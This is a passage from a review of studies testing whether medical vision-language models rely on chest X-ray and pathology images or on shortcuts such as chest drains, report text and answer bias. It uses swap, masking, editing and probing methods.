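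| Qwen3-VL-32B | Uses the image | 48.4 | 76.7 | 49.6 | 26.3 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | Unstable | 15.0 | 92.1 | 8.7 | 0.8 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | Ignores the image | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Two text-only models | Ignore the image | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

LLaVA-Med, with its constant Yes, is the clearest failure. The two text-only models are controls, so their place in the table is guaranteed.

Mistral-Small-4, the largest system in the audit with 119 billion parameters, usually answered No. It answered Yes on only 25 of the 452 X-rays with a marked finding. Some of its answers changed when it was shown another patient's X-ray, but they changed almost as often when the new patient had the same status as when the status was reversed. On MIMIC-CXR its SSP was 1.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

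The other four systems follow the label to some extent, with SSPs between 22.7 and 41.8 on MIMIC-CXR. But when an X-ray they answered correctly is replaced with one that has the opposite label, they still give the same, now incorrect, answer between 40% and 52% of the time.

The opposite-label swap can't separate ignoring an X-ray from misreading it. A reader who studies every X-ray but misjudges 35% of them would also keep about 35% of their answers under the swap. The result therefore doesn't establish that these systems ignored the X-ray about half the time. The audit showed every X-ray at only 224 by 224 pixels, which may also have hidden small findings such as the thin line of a pneumothorax.

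The three multimodal systems in this group have a higher UAR than OFR, which misreading alone doesn't explain. When shown noise or a cat, they switched to No and kept only 25% to 41% of their correct answers, so most of those correct answers had been Yes. For an answer of Yes, OFR measures whether the system says No when the finding is absent. A system that leans towards Yes does badly on OFR for these answers and well on UAR.

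How much the systems rely on the image depends on the finding. On pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), the four systems changed between 67% and 92% of their correct answers under the opposite-label swap. On atelectasis, three of the four changed only 2% to 6%. An OFR of about 50% is therefore an average over findings where the answer usually changes with the X-ray and findings where the system gives nearly every patient the same answer. Kale and Bajwa's result that MedGemma tends to report atelectasis in patients who don't have it is consistent with this.

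Wrong labels also lower the scores. The labels were extracted from the radiology reports by software, so some are wrong. If a share $e$ of the replacement X-rays has the wrong label, even a perfect reader gets an SSP of $100(1-2e)$, which is 80 when one label in ten is wrong. For fluid in the lungs (oedema), MIMIC-CXR had too few patients whose reports clearly ruled it out, so the researchers used patients with an uncertain label as the negative cases. Leaving out the questions with uncertain labels changed the swap measures by at most 2.8 points.

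The image-only classifier has an advantage on both collections because the researchers trained it on X-rays from each, including over 80% of those used as replacements on MIMIC-CXR. MedGemma's training also included MIMIC-CXR, though not for this test. On CheXpert, MedGemma stays in the same group with a similar OFR, which is some reassurance that it isn't just recalling the MIMIC-CXR X-rays.

All eight systems have public weights, so the audit doesn't cover the leading commercial models. The closest evidence for those is Gu and colleagues' image replacement test, in which GPT-5 often switched to the answer that fitted the new image. That test didn't include a same-label swap for comparison.

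### How a model without images scores 91.8%

MedGemma-27B-text, the audit's main text-only control, answered Yes to 92.6% of the questions about whether a finding is present. This result looks better or worse depending on which part of the question set we consider.

| Part of the question set | Text-only control | Always Yes | Always No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked findings (452) | 91.8% | 100% | 0% |
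| Mixed answers (1,400) | 46.4% | 46.4% | 53.6% |
| Report sentences (696) | 46.1% | 17.2% | 82.8% |
| All questions (2,548) | 55.3% | 48.0% | 52.0% |

On the marked findings, the control scored 4.5 points higher than Gemma-4, even though it received no X-rays. A benchmark made only of such questions would rank the control above Gemma-4, which demonstrably uses the image, and would rank LLaVA-Med, which always answered Yes, above both. Over the whole set, the control still outscored LLaVA-Med and Mistral-Small-4.

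The advantage disappears when the answers are mixed. The control's balanced accuracy on those 1,400 questions was 49.5%, about chance, and the four systems that use the image beat it by 9 to 17 points. On CheXpert, its balanced accuracy was 49.6%, and the same four systems beat it by 11 to 19 points.

The results on the report sentences are less encouraging for the multimodal systems. Gemma-4 and Qwen3-VL were about 29 points more accurate than the control, but their balanced accuracy was no better. Most of the sentences contained an error, so a system could gain accuracy by answering No more often. The comparison also leaves out 251 sentences on which the control declined to answer and asked for the image. Counting those refusals as wrong would lower the control's accuracy over the whole question set from 55.3% to 49.8%, even though asking for the image was a reasonable response.

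### When the prompt also contains a report

The text in the audit contains little besides the name of a finding. A radiology report contains much more, and a model that has one may rely less on the X-ray. In *Modalens*, Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with MedGemma-27B. They asked 14 yes-or-no questions about each of 3,199 X-rays from 293 MIMIC-CXR patients, giving 44,786 trials. In each trial, they swapped the X-ray but kept the question and the original report, then repeated the swap with no report in the prompt.

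Without the report, the model changed its answer in 20.9% of the trials. With the report, it did so in 4.3%.

The model often changed its answer in the wrong trials, even though its 20.9% rate of answer changes equals the share of trials in which the label of the finding in question changed. In 800 trials where hand-assigned labels showed a change, the model's answer without the report matched the new X-ray's label only 51.9% of the time. With the report, this fell to 37.8%.

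With the report included, the model still changed a few answers, but again no more often when the label had changed. In a version of the test with a slightly different prompt, it changed its answer in 4.3% of trials where the label had changed and 4.8% of trials where it hadn't. Mistral-Small-4 showed a similar pattern in the audit, although the rates here cover all answers, not just correct ones.

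The model seems to keep its answer after an image swap mostly because the report contains the answer, not simply because long text distracts it from the image. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues tested this with one question per X-ray. After a swap, the model changed 1.4% of its answers with the full report, 8.2% with unrelated prose of the same length, and 10.3% with no text. When the researchers deleted only the sentences that mentioned the finding, it changed 11.6%. When they rewrote those sentences to state the opposite and kept the original X-ray, the model's answers agreed with the original label only 4.3% of the time.

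Relying on the report can be reasonable, because a radiologist wrote it after looking at the X-ray, and the model reads X-rays less well than a radiologist does. The model's balanced accuracy was 77.0% with the report alone, 71.7% with both the report and the X-ray, and 66.5% with the X-ray alone. The drop from adding the X-ray doesn't prove that the X-ray misled the model, because the labels come from the reports. Any answer that departs from the report counts as an error, even if it correctly describes something the radiologist missed.

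The risk arises when the report is out of date. In all but 19 of the 3,199 cases, the replacement X-ray came from the same patient at another time, as if a hospital system had attached last month's report to today's X-ray. The model had no dates to compare, but warning it that the report might be wrong and might not describe the image made little difference. It changed 1.5% of its answers after a swap with the warning, compared with 1.2% without it.

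The effect also appeared in two sizes of Qwen3.5 and in LLaVA-NeXT, where removing the report raised the rate of changed answers by 13 to 20 percentage points. Like MedGemma, these models rely on the report. But without it they did no better than chance on the X-ray questions used, so the additional changed answers aren't evidence that they can read X-rays.

The effect varies by finding. Without a report, MedGemma-27B answers Yes to nearly every question about atelectasis or medical devices, so showing it another patient's X-ray rarely changes its answer. For devices, it changed 11.0% of its answers with the report and 1.4% without it. A text-heavy prompt can therefore make a model look more responsive to the image if its answers would otherwise be constant.

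### What else differs between two patients

An opposite-label swap changes the patient as well as the finding. The two X-rays may also differ in other diseases, medical devices, and the patient's build and position. Lotfinia and colleagues match the replacements only on the label of the finding, and they point out that an answer could depend on any of these differences.

A model could get a high SSP by detecting chest tubes instead of collapsed lungs. Suppose it answers Yes whenever a chest tube is visible, and that tubes appear in 80% of patients with a pneumothorax, as in ChestX-ray14, and in 10% of those without. It would be right on 80% of the replacement X-rays with a pneumothorax and 90% of those without, giving an SSP of $80 + 90 - 100 = 70$, far above that of any system in the audit.

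A high SSP is therefore good evidence that the answer depends on the image, and much weaker evidence that it depends on the disease. The image-only classifier has the highest SSP on both collections, but it too could be relying on cues such as a drain.

Choosing replacement images more carefully helps only partly. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues usually took both X-rays from the same patient, which removes differences in build, but a drain still tends to be present when the pneumothorax is and absent when it isn't. In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar and colleagues use CLIP, a general-purpose model that can measure how alike two images are, to find a similar-looking image with a different correct answer. This makes it harder for a model to succeed on overall appearance alone, but two X-rays can look alike overall even if only one shows the thin tube of a drain.

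In *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Gurram (2026) objects to swapping whole images for this reason and instead uses software to paint over the lesion, leaving the rest of the image unchanged. This removes the differences between patients but makes the label less certain. Two trainee physicians who examined the edited images without knowing which were which still reported the finding in 54.7% of their readings of images from which the software was supposed to have erased it.

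## When a model uses the image, does it use the disease itself?

A disease is rarely the only unusual thing on an X-ray. Seriously ill patients often have tubes and wires, several diseases at once, and X-rays taken in bed with a portable machine. A model could use any of these instead of the disease.

### Tubes, scanners, positions and other diseases

Researchers first documented reliance on cues other than the disease in image classifiers. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that one classifier was much better at detecting a pneumothorax when the X-ray showed a chest drain. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) cites a starker result, in which classifiers performed well on chest X-rays even with the lungs masked out.

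Sourget and colleagues then tested six vision-language models of the CLIP type, which turn an image and a phrase into vectors and measure how similar the two are. Because these models don't write answers, the researchers compared each X-ray with the phrases "Chest Pneumothorax" and "Chest No Findings". In one group of X-rays, every patient with a pneumothorax had a drain, and in the other group none did.

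Five of the six models did better on the group with drains. Their scores were 0.09 to 0.30 higher on a scale that adjusts for how rare the disease is, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The exception, CXR-CLIP, had an AUC of 0.45 for pneumothorax on another dataset, which is no better than guessing, so it had little accuracy to lose on patients without drains. As with the older classifiers, the gap may be partly due to larger collapses in patients with drains.

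The evidence about MedCLIP, one of the six models, depends on the method. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* trained simple classifiers on the output of MedCLIP's image encoder and found a much smaller gap between films with drains (AUC 0.840) and films without (0.812). The same paper reports higher confidence on films without a pneumothorax if they showed a drain. This is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it seems, because the paper defines confidence as the distance of a prediction from 50%, so higher confidence could also mean a firmer No. In addition, software assigned the drain labels for these films, and when the researchers examined five images, they found a drain in three that the software had labelled "no drain".

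The paper also compared X-rays from two manufacturers' machines to see whether the scanner affected the predictions. The test set had only four pneumothorax cases from one manufacturer, and that manufacturer's images also had a letter "R" in the corner. The comparison therefore can't show whether the scanner, the letter or neither had an effect.

The patient's position is another possible cue. A patient who can stand usually faces the detector, so the X-rays pass from back to front. Portable machines usually take the image from front to back, often with the patient in bed. In their swap test, Lotfinia and colleagues chose replacement X-rays by label, so a replacement could have either view. On the 680 questions where both replacements had the same view as the original, the answers of the four systems that use the image still followed the label, but their swap specificity premiums were 16.1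 to 33.5, compared with 22.7 to 41.8 on all questions. The view may therefore have contributed to the original result, although these 680 questions could also differ from the rest in other ways.

Other diseases can serve as cues too. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used image-generating software to add one disease to normal chest X-rays and measured how four models' predictions for other diseases changed. Two were foundation models, which learn from very large datasets. Ark+ was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for every other disease by 20 to 58 percentile points.

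Some of these increases may be correct, because the software changed more than the researchers asked it to. A radiologist and a radiology resident checked the edited images and found an enlarged heart in 35–50% of those meant to show some other disease, and in 92% of those meant to show oedema (fluid in the lungs). The oedema figure makes medical sense because a failing heart often causes oedema. A model that predicts an enlarged heart in these images may have detected one. A change in the hernia prediction when the software has added oedema is harder to justify.

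### Hiding the region that shows the disease

Hiding the disease is a more direct test than comparing patients. Lotfinia and colleagues did this for the 452 questions in their audit where a radiologist had drawn a box around the finding on the image. They blacked out the box, asked the same question again and counted how many correct answers changed. The finding is present in all 452 cases, so each of these changes was from Yes to No.

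As a control, the researchers also placed a rectangle of the same size elsewhere, either in the corner farthest from the finding or at a matched position, usually the mirror image on the other side of the chest. They define three measures:

- CGR (causal grounding rate) is the percentage of correct answers that change when the marked region is hidden.
- IS (irrelevant-mask stability) is the percentage that stay the same when an equal area elsewhere is hidden.
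- GSP (grounding specificity premium) is the difference between the two rates of change:

$$\mathrm{GSP} = \mathrm{CGR} - (100 - \mathrm{IS}).$$

The table gives the percentage of correct answers that changed under each rectangle.

| System | Marked region (CGR) | Corner | Matched position | GSP, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5 | 5.6 | 15.3 | 18.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8 | 3.0 | 9.6 | 19.8 |
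| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5 | 9.8 | 13.5 | 4.0 |
| Image-only classifier | 6.3 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 3.5 |

(Gemma's GSP differs slightly from the subtraction because it covers only cases that the system answered under every condition.)

The GSP is reliably above zero for all four systems, so each depends to some extent on the marked region. The effect is small for Qwen3-VL and the image-only classifier. LLaVA-Med always answers Yes, so none of its answers changed. Mistral-Small-4 answered Yes to only 25 of the questions, which is too few for a useful result.

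The matched rectangle may correct too much, because some diseases affect both lungs and the mirrored rectangle then hides real evidence. In the three multimodal systems, rectangles at the mirrored position changed 11–19% of correct answers. Rectangles that were moved along that side to avoid overlapping the box changed 3–6%.

### Why hiding the disease often changes nothing

The systems kept at least two thirds of their correct answers when the marked region was hidden. A system could do this by giving every patient the same answer, by using a shortcut, or by using good evidence in the rest of the image. The results for individual findings help separate these explanations.

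When the region was hidden, three of the four systems changed none of their answers about atelectasis. Three of the four also rarely changed these answers in the opposite-label swap. They probably answer Yes for nearly every patient, so hiding the region doesn't affect their answers.

Consolidation is different. All four systems changed at least two thirds of their correct answers on pneumonia and consolidation when the replacement X-ray had the opposite label, so something in the image affects their answers. Yet hiding the marked consolidation changed only 9.2% of Gemma-4's correct answers. Gemma-4 may have used a second patch of disease that remained visible, or it may have used a tube, the patient's position or another disease. A second patch is possible because 176 of the 452 cases come from X-rays where the radiologist drew several boxes for the finding, and the researchers hid only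 one box at a time. When only single-box cases are counted, Gemma-4's overall rate of changed answers rises from 29.8% to 37.6%, but Qwen3-VL's falls from 17.5% to 13.3%, so the extra boxes explain at most part of the result.

The image-only classifier shows the same pattern more strongly. Its answers follow the label more closely than any other system's in the audit but depend least on the marked region. It may use evidence spread across the whole image or cues unrelated to the disease.

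Blacking out an enlarged heart still shows its width, because a box drawn closely around the heart is about as wide as the heart. The question is about that width. Doing so changed only 3.0% of Qwen3-VL's correct answers and 1.0% of the classifier's, even though the two radiologists who checked a sample of the boxes rated every heart box in it as accurate. The rates were much higher for Gemma-4 (48.0%) and MedGemma (35.1%), but these models aren't necessarily better at reading hearts.

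When the marked region was hidden, MedGemma changed 69.7% of its correct answers about oedema, its highest rate for any finding. But oedema usually spreads through both lungs, and hiding an equal area at the matched position also changed 33–58% of the multimodal systems' answers. The radiologists rated almost none of the boxes marking oedema as accurate.

Many of the other boxes were also inaccurate. Two radiologists each rated 120 boxes, 15 for each of eight findings. One judged that 58 covered the main location of the finding, and the other judged that 47 did. They agreed on only 40 boxes that did. If a box misses most of the disease, even a perfect reader can still answer Yes after the box is blacked out.

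### Confidence doesn't reveal which answers depend on the disease

Lotfinia and colleagues examined whether models are more confident when their answers depend on the disease. They compared the probability each system gave to its correct answers in two groups: those that changed after they hid the diseased region, and those that did not.

| System | Confidence when the answer changed | Confidence when it stayed the same |
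|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 97.9% | 99.7% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 95.0% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 82.3% | 93.5% |
| Image-only classifier | 68.7% | 91.2% |

Confidence was lower in all four systems when the answer depended on the marked region, so high confidence is no sign that a model relied on the disease. This doesn't show that relying on the disease lowers confidence, because the test would tend to produce the same pattern anyway: an answer that starts close to 50% needs only a small disturbance to flip. Confidence was also high when the systems were wrong, averaging between 81% and 98%.

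### What radiologists do with the same black rectangles

To interpret a rate such as 17.5%, we need to know what a competent reader would do. Lotfinia and colleagues asked two radiologists to answer questions about 200 X-rays, half with the finding and half without. The radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the eight systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%.

Most of the difference came from X-rays without the finding. The systems that use the image detected 73–95% of the findings that were present, roughly as many as the radiologists did. But they answered Yes for 40–49% of the patients who didn't have the finding.

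On a second set of 80 X-rays that all showed the finding, LLaVA-Med scored 100% because it answered Yes every time, while three radiologists scored between 59% and 81%. A test with only these X-rays would have missed the model's failure to recognize patients without the finding.

The two radiologists also read versions with the black rectangles added of the 100 X-rays that showed the finding. When the rectangle covered the marked region, one radiologist changed 38.4% of their correct answers and the other changed 13.3%. The three multimodal systems were between the two, changing 20.5–27.7%.

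A low rate does not necessarily mean that a reader uses a shortcut. The radiologist who changed only 13.3% of their answers was more accurate than every system. The researchers had asked the radiologists to judge from the rest of the image if a box covered the region they needed, and the rest often still showed something they could use. Inaccurate boxes also explain part of the low rates. On the 50 X-rays whose boxes one of the radiologists rated as accurate, the rates rose to 62.2% for one radiologist and only 24.4% for the other.

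The human rates also have weaknesses. The radiologists saw each of these patients several times, in separate sessions, and may have remembered some of them. They also viewed the images at 512 by 512 pixels, while the systems received them at 224 by 224. But resolution probably doesn't explain the systems' low rates. When the researchers tested the multimodal systems on 100 cases at the higher resolution, the rate fell for Gemma-4 and MedGemma and rose by only two points for Qwen3-VL.

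A model may also keep its answer for a different reason than a radiologist does. A radiologist can usually say No when the disease is absent, but the systems answered Yes for nearly half of the patients without the finding. In some cases, they would probably have kept answering Yes whatever the researchers hid.

The view of the X-ray may matter too. Hiding the marked region changed 72.1% of Gemma-4's correct answers on back-to-front images but only 21.0% on front-to-back ones, which mostly come from portable machines and sicker patients. This may be because signs of a bedside X-ray make Gemma-4 more likely to answer Yes. But sicker patients may also have more disease outside the marked region, and the two groups of images contained different mixes of findings.

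### Hidden regions and written reports

Some models write a full radiology report instead of answering a question. *SHOVIR* (Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them by hiding marked regions in X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and PadChest-GR and comparing the findings reported before and after. It distinguishes two kinds of failure. In a direct shortcut, the model still reports a finding after the visible evidence for it has been hidden. In a contextual shortcut, hiding other diseases in the image makes the model worse at detecting a finding that is still visible.

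Both kinds varied widely between models and datasets, and the models that wrote the best reports didn't necessarily rank highest on grounding. A fluent, mostly correct report is therefore weak evidence that each statement in it is based on the relevant part of the image.

However, such a test is not enough to justify the word "shortcut". By the first definition, a radiologist who correctly identifies a disease from what remains visible around a black rectangle has used a direct shortcut. Contextual shortcuts can also be medically sound. An enlarged heart makes it more likely that a hazy lung contains fluid, so a careful reader may be less sure of the fluid when the heart is hidden. Part of the loss may also come from covering any part of the image. In the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues, rectangles at the matched position changed 10–15% of the multimodal systems' correct answers even though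 the marked region stayed visible.

### Where pathology models direct their attention

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?*, compared how accurately models answer questions about tissue images with how well the models' attention matches the evidence. They used images in which experts had drawn a box around a named structure. For each image, they took the attention weights that link the structure's name to the parts of the image, and marked the region that these weights highlight. If $A$ is the highlighted region and $B$ the expert's box, then the intersection over union is

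$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{area of } A \cap B}{\text{area of } A \cup B}.$$

It is 100% for a perfect match and 0% if the two regions don't touch.

Training on pathology improved accuracy more reliably than this overlap. Zhang and colleagues compared four pathology models with their general-purpose counterparts. All four were more accurate, but two had a lower overlap and the other two had only a slightly higher one. For example, Patho-R1-7B, which was built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 63.6% on the researchers' new question set, compared with 53.8% for Qwen2.5-VL. But on 380 images with boxes, its overlap (IoU) was 17.4%, compared with 23.3% for Qwen2.5-VL.

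The attention was also very diffuse. To measure this, the researchers computed

$$\frac{N_{\text{eff}}}{N} = \frac{e^{H(p)}}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of image patches, $p$ is the distribution of attention over them and $H(p)$ is its entropy. The ratio is 1 if every patch receives equal attention and $1/N$ if one patch receives all of it. It was above 0.9 for every model. Asking about a different structure in the same image often left the attention map nearly unchanged.

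A high recall can therefore be misleading. Recall is the share of the expert's box that the highlighted region covers. On a second set of 120 images, Qwen3-VL-8B had a recall of 80.3%, but only 10.1% of the highlighted region was inside the box. The region must have been roughly eight times the size of the box.

These results are only weak evidence that the models use the wrong parts of the image. When attention is almost uniform, a map of its highest values reflects small differences that may not affect the answer. Image encoders also mix information between patches, so a patch outside the box can carry information about the structure inside it. The accuracy and overlap figures come from different questions, so we can't infer from a low overlap what a model used for any particular correct answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan's comparison of attention with disease boxes on X-rays has similar limits.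 Researchers can at least measure whether the answer changes when they hide a region.

### Editing only the disease

Ideally, researchers would change only the disease. Suppose they could edit an X-ray to remove the signs of a collapsed lung but leave the patient, the position and the chest tube unchanged. A model that relied on the lung would switch its answer to No, while a model that relied on the tube would still answer Yes. The image would also have no black rectangle that could affect the answer. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest such edited X-rays as a more faithful test than their own.

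The software that makes these edits has often learned the same associations that the test is meant to detect. *Leveraging Vision-Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image-Attribute Relationships in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes an image editor that removed the patient's pacemaker when prompted to remove an enlarged heart. A model that relied on the pacemaker would correctly switch its answer to No on that image, and researchers might conclude that it had assessed the heart.

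An editor can also fail by changing too little. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) points out that copying the original image perfectly preserves the areas that should stay the same but doesn't make the edit. Researchers therefore have to check both that the disease is gone and that the rest of the image hasn't changed.

Gurram, who used software to paint over lesions, compares each erasure with a control edit. For the control, the software fills in an area of the same shape elsewhere in the original image, leaving the lesion untouched. A model can report the lesion, say that it is absent or refer the case to a doctor. The evidence sensitivity gap is

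$$\mathrm{ESG} = P(\text{absent or refer} \mid \text{lesion erased}) - P(\text{absent or refer} \mid \text{other tissue erased}).$$

ESG is 0 for a model that always gives the same answer and 1 for a model that reads perfectly edited images without error. On 219 images with lesions, including X-rays, brain scans and colonoscopy images, nine commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had ESGs between 0.27 and 0.47. After the lesions were erased from the images, the models still reported 41–62% of them.

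The trainee physicians in the same study also reported a finding in over half of their readings of images with erased lesions, so many erasures may have left signs of disease behind. The results across all image types combined therefore can't show that the models ignored the missing lesions.

The colonoscopy result is more convincing because the physicians' readings supported the claim that the software had removed the polyps. The commercial models still reported 45% of these polyps.

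The wording of the questions alone doesn't seem to explain these false reports. Questions about unedited images with no lesion also named a finding, yet the same models reported a lesion in only 9–31% of those images. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different mixes of body parts, but it suggests that something in the edited images makes a Yes more likely, such as remains of the lesion or other features that accompany it.

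Visible traces of editing are probably not the main reason the models still report erased lesions. Gemini 4 Argon, one of the nine models, classified 61 of the 219 erased images as unedited, and the nine models still reported 41–64% of the lesions in those images. Traces can also make a model less likely to report a lesion. On a subset of 125 cases, Gemini reported 32.8% of the lesions erased with the standard software but only 8.8% of those erased with a cruder tool. Gurram attributes the drop to Gemini detecting the unnaturally smooth patches. A model may therefore answer No after an edit because it detected the editing, even if it never relied on the lesion.

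## Do the model's internal representations contain medical concepts, and does the answer use them?

Hiding part of an X-ray can show that an answer depends on that part, but not what the model recognised there. To investigate that, researchers examine the model's activations, the list of numbers that represents each input token at each layer. MedGemma-4B, for example, has 34 layers and uses 2,560 numbers per token at each one. The activations at the last token before the answer are especially useful because the model computes the first word of its answer from them.

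The statement that a model "has the concept of pneumothorax" can mean three different things:

- The activations carry information about pneumothorax. Researchers test this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to tell from the activations whether the X-ray shows one.
- The model has a distinct feature for pneumothorax, meaning one direction in its activations that responds to pneumothorax and little else. Researchers search for such features with sparse autoencoders.
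- The answer depends on that information or feature. Researchers test this by changing the activations and checking whether the answer changes.

Evidence for one of these claims isn't evidence for the others. For instance, a model's activations might contain information about which hospital took an X-ray, even if that information doesn't affect any of the model's answers.

### Two models that always answered No

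Kale and Bajwa trained linear probes to detect pneumothorax from the last-layer activations of Qwen2.5-VL and HuatuoGPT-Vision, the two models that had answered No for every patient. They never used films from the same patient for both training and testing. On films with cleaner labels, the probes reached an AUC of 0.72 to 0.75, so the activations differed between patients with and without a pneumothorax.

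Every question was about pneumothorax, so the probe couldn't have predicted the answer from the wording. But it could have detected chest drains, which are used to treat pneumothorax, instead of the condition itself, and Qwen2.5-VL recognises tubes in many of the positive films.

Kale and Bajwa conclude that the model represents the finding internally but that this information doesn't reach its output. The model's constant answer of No doesn't quite prove this. Signs of a pneumothorax might raise the probability of Yes from 0.1% to 10%, which would affect the output, but too weakly to change the answer.

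Probe results also depend on how researchers choose the layer. Picking the best of many layers after seeing their scores can overstate performance, because some layers score well by chance. With noisier labels, Qwen2.5-VL's best layer gave an AUC of 0.634, but the AUC fell to 0.578 when the choice of layer was part of the cross-validation.

### Probes that outperform the model's own answers

Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios (2026), in *MedProb*, applied probes to whole benchmarks. They used closed questions from PathVQA, SLAKE and VQA-RAD, and 14 pairs of models, each consisting of a general-purpose model and a medical version of it. For each layer $\ell$, they took the activations $h^{(\ell)}$ at the last input token and trained a classifier

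$$P(\text{answer} \mid h^{(\ell)}) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W^{(\ell)} h^{(\ell)} + b^{(\ell)}\right),$$

which gives a probability for each answer option. Training adjusted only $W^{(\ell)}$ and $b^{(\ell)}$, using up to 1,000 questions per benchmark, and left the model itself unchanged. The researchers chose the layer on separate validation questions and then measured accuracy on the test questions.

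The probes were much more accurate than the models' own answers. Averaged over the three benchmarks, Gemma-4B answered 57.1% of questions correctly, while its probe answered 79.5% correctly. For Qwen3-VL-30B, the figures were 73.4% and 84.6%. The gap was widest on PathVQA, where the general-purpose models in the main comparison scored 55–63% and their probes scored 82–87%. Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the way knowledge is elicited from the models limits their performance more than a lack of knowledge does.

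Part of the gap comes from how the models produce answers. Scoring each model on the option it gave the highest probability, instead of on its written answer, raised average accuracy across three models from 59.8% to 64.4%. The probes reached 78.6%, so the written format accounts for about a quarter of the gap. The order of the options also matters. InternVL3-1B's accuracy differed by 10.5 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last, while its probe's accuracy differed by 2.1 points.

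### Could the probe have learned the benchmark?

A probe trained on 1,000 benchmark questions can learn that certain wordings usually go with Yes without using the image, because the activations at the last token also contain information about the question. To test for this, Nourbakhsh and colleagues retrained the probes for two models with a black image in place of each scan, and again with each question paired with the wrong image.

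| Model and benchmark | Model's own answers | Probe, correct image | Probe, black image | Probe, wrong image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B, SLAKE | 69.9% | 82.4% | 67.2% | 66.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B, VQA-RAD | 68.1% | 76.0% | 68.4% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, SLAKE | 76.6% | 84.1% | 67.7% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VQA-RAD | 69.6% | 75.3% | 68.4% | 69.1% |

The correct image raises probe accuracy by about 15 points on SLAKE and 7 on VQA-RAD, so the activations carry usable information from the image. But the probes still get about two thirds of the questions right without it. On VQA-RAD, Llama's probe with a black image does as well as Llama itself with the scan. A probe's total accuracy therefore doesn't measure how much information about the image the activations carry.

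This control covers SLAKE and VQA-RAD, but the largest gap between probes and models is on PathVQA, where even more can be inferred from the text. The larger PathoJev model, which had trained on PathVQA questions, answered 86% of the yes-or-no questions correctly without images, so the probes' 82–87% could also come mostly from the text. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues fine-tuned models on each benchmark, the models' answers matched the probes' accuracy on PathVQA, while the probes stayed ahead by 5 and 11 points on SLAKE and VQA-RAD. At least on PathVQA, much of the probes' original advantage may have come from training on the benchmark.

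Another common control is to shuffle the labels, giving each training question the answer to another question. A linear classifier with thousands of inputs can fit 1,000 examples perfectly even if their labels are random, so the check is how well the probe does on test questions. If it still beats guessing there, something is wrong with the procedure. But this control doesn't show whether the original probe relied on wording. Shuffling breaks the link between wording and answers as well as the link between images and answers, so a probe that relied only on wording would also fall to chance. A better version would shuffle answers only among questions with the same wording, which would keep the link between wording and answers but remove what the image adds. Leaving out the image has much the same effect, so it is the more useful of the two standard controls here.

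Medical training didn't consistently make the answers easier to decode. In six of the 14 pairs, the probe did better on the general-purpose model, and it scored 4.9 points higher on Gemma-4B than on MedGemma-4B. The biggest gain from medical training was 11.3 points, for MediX-R1-2B. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggest this may be due to reinforcement learning, but MediX-R1 had also trained on questions from all three benchmarks. Training on the benchmarks doesn't fully explain the gain either, since two MedMO models had done the same and did slightly worse than their general-purpose versions.

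### Information that reaches the encoder but not the answer

A stricter test would change an image and measure both whether the change can be detected in the model's activations and whether it alters the answer. Lotfinia and colleagues measured how blacking out diseased regions affected answers. The closest test of both comes from outside medicine. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of an everyday image that the question was about. On 83 questions, probes on the image encoders of six models distinguished blurred from clear images with 72–79% accuracy, but the models' most likely answer changed in only 2–11% of cases.

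The encoders therefore registered changes that rarely affected the answer. But Zhang had chosen these questions because one of the models barely reacted to the blur, so we would expect few answers to change. The study also overstates the gap by subtracting the rate of changed answers from the probe's accuracy, which gives 0.66 to 0.71. Even an encoder that registered nothing would produce a gap of nearly 0.5, because a probe that guesses is right half the time. Detecting blur is also much easier than recognising a disease.

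### Searching for separate features

A single number in a model's activations usually responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them by rewriting the activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. For activations $x$, the version in Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), *MedSAE*, computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

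The first equation calculates how active each feature is, with ReLU setting negative values to zero. The second rebuilds the activations from the features. Each feature $i$ has its own direction $w_i$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which it adds to the activations in proportion to $f_i$. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1,$$

where the first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises activity, which pushes most features to zero.

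Renzulli and colleagues applied this to MedCLIP, which represents a chest X-ray as 512 numbers. Their autoencoder has 8,192 features, of which about 16 are active for a typical image. To name a feature, they showed MedGemma the X-rays that activated it most and asked what these had in common. They then gave MedGemma the description and a set of images, half of which activated the feature, and asked which images matched it. For 21 distinct descriptions, MedGemma was right at least 70% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Only two of MedCLIP's original numbers did as well.

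Many of the descriptions are recognisably medical, such as fluid around the right lung or an enlarged heart with fluid in the lungs. But four of the 21 descriptions also mention lines, tubes or cardiac devices. One describes a severe pneumothorax on the right side with "multiple lines/tubes in place". If a model used this feature to detect a pneumothorax, it could still be relying on a chest drain.

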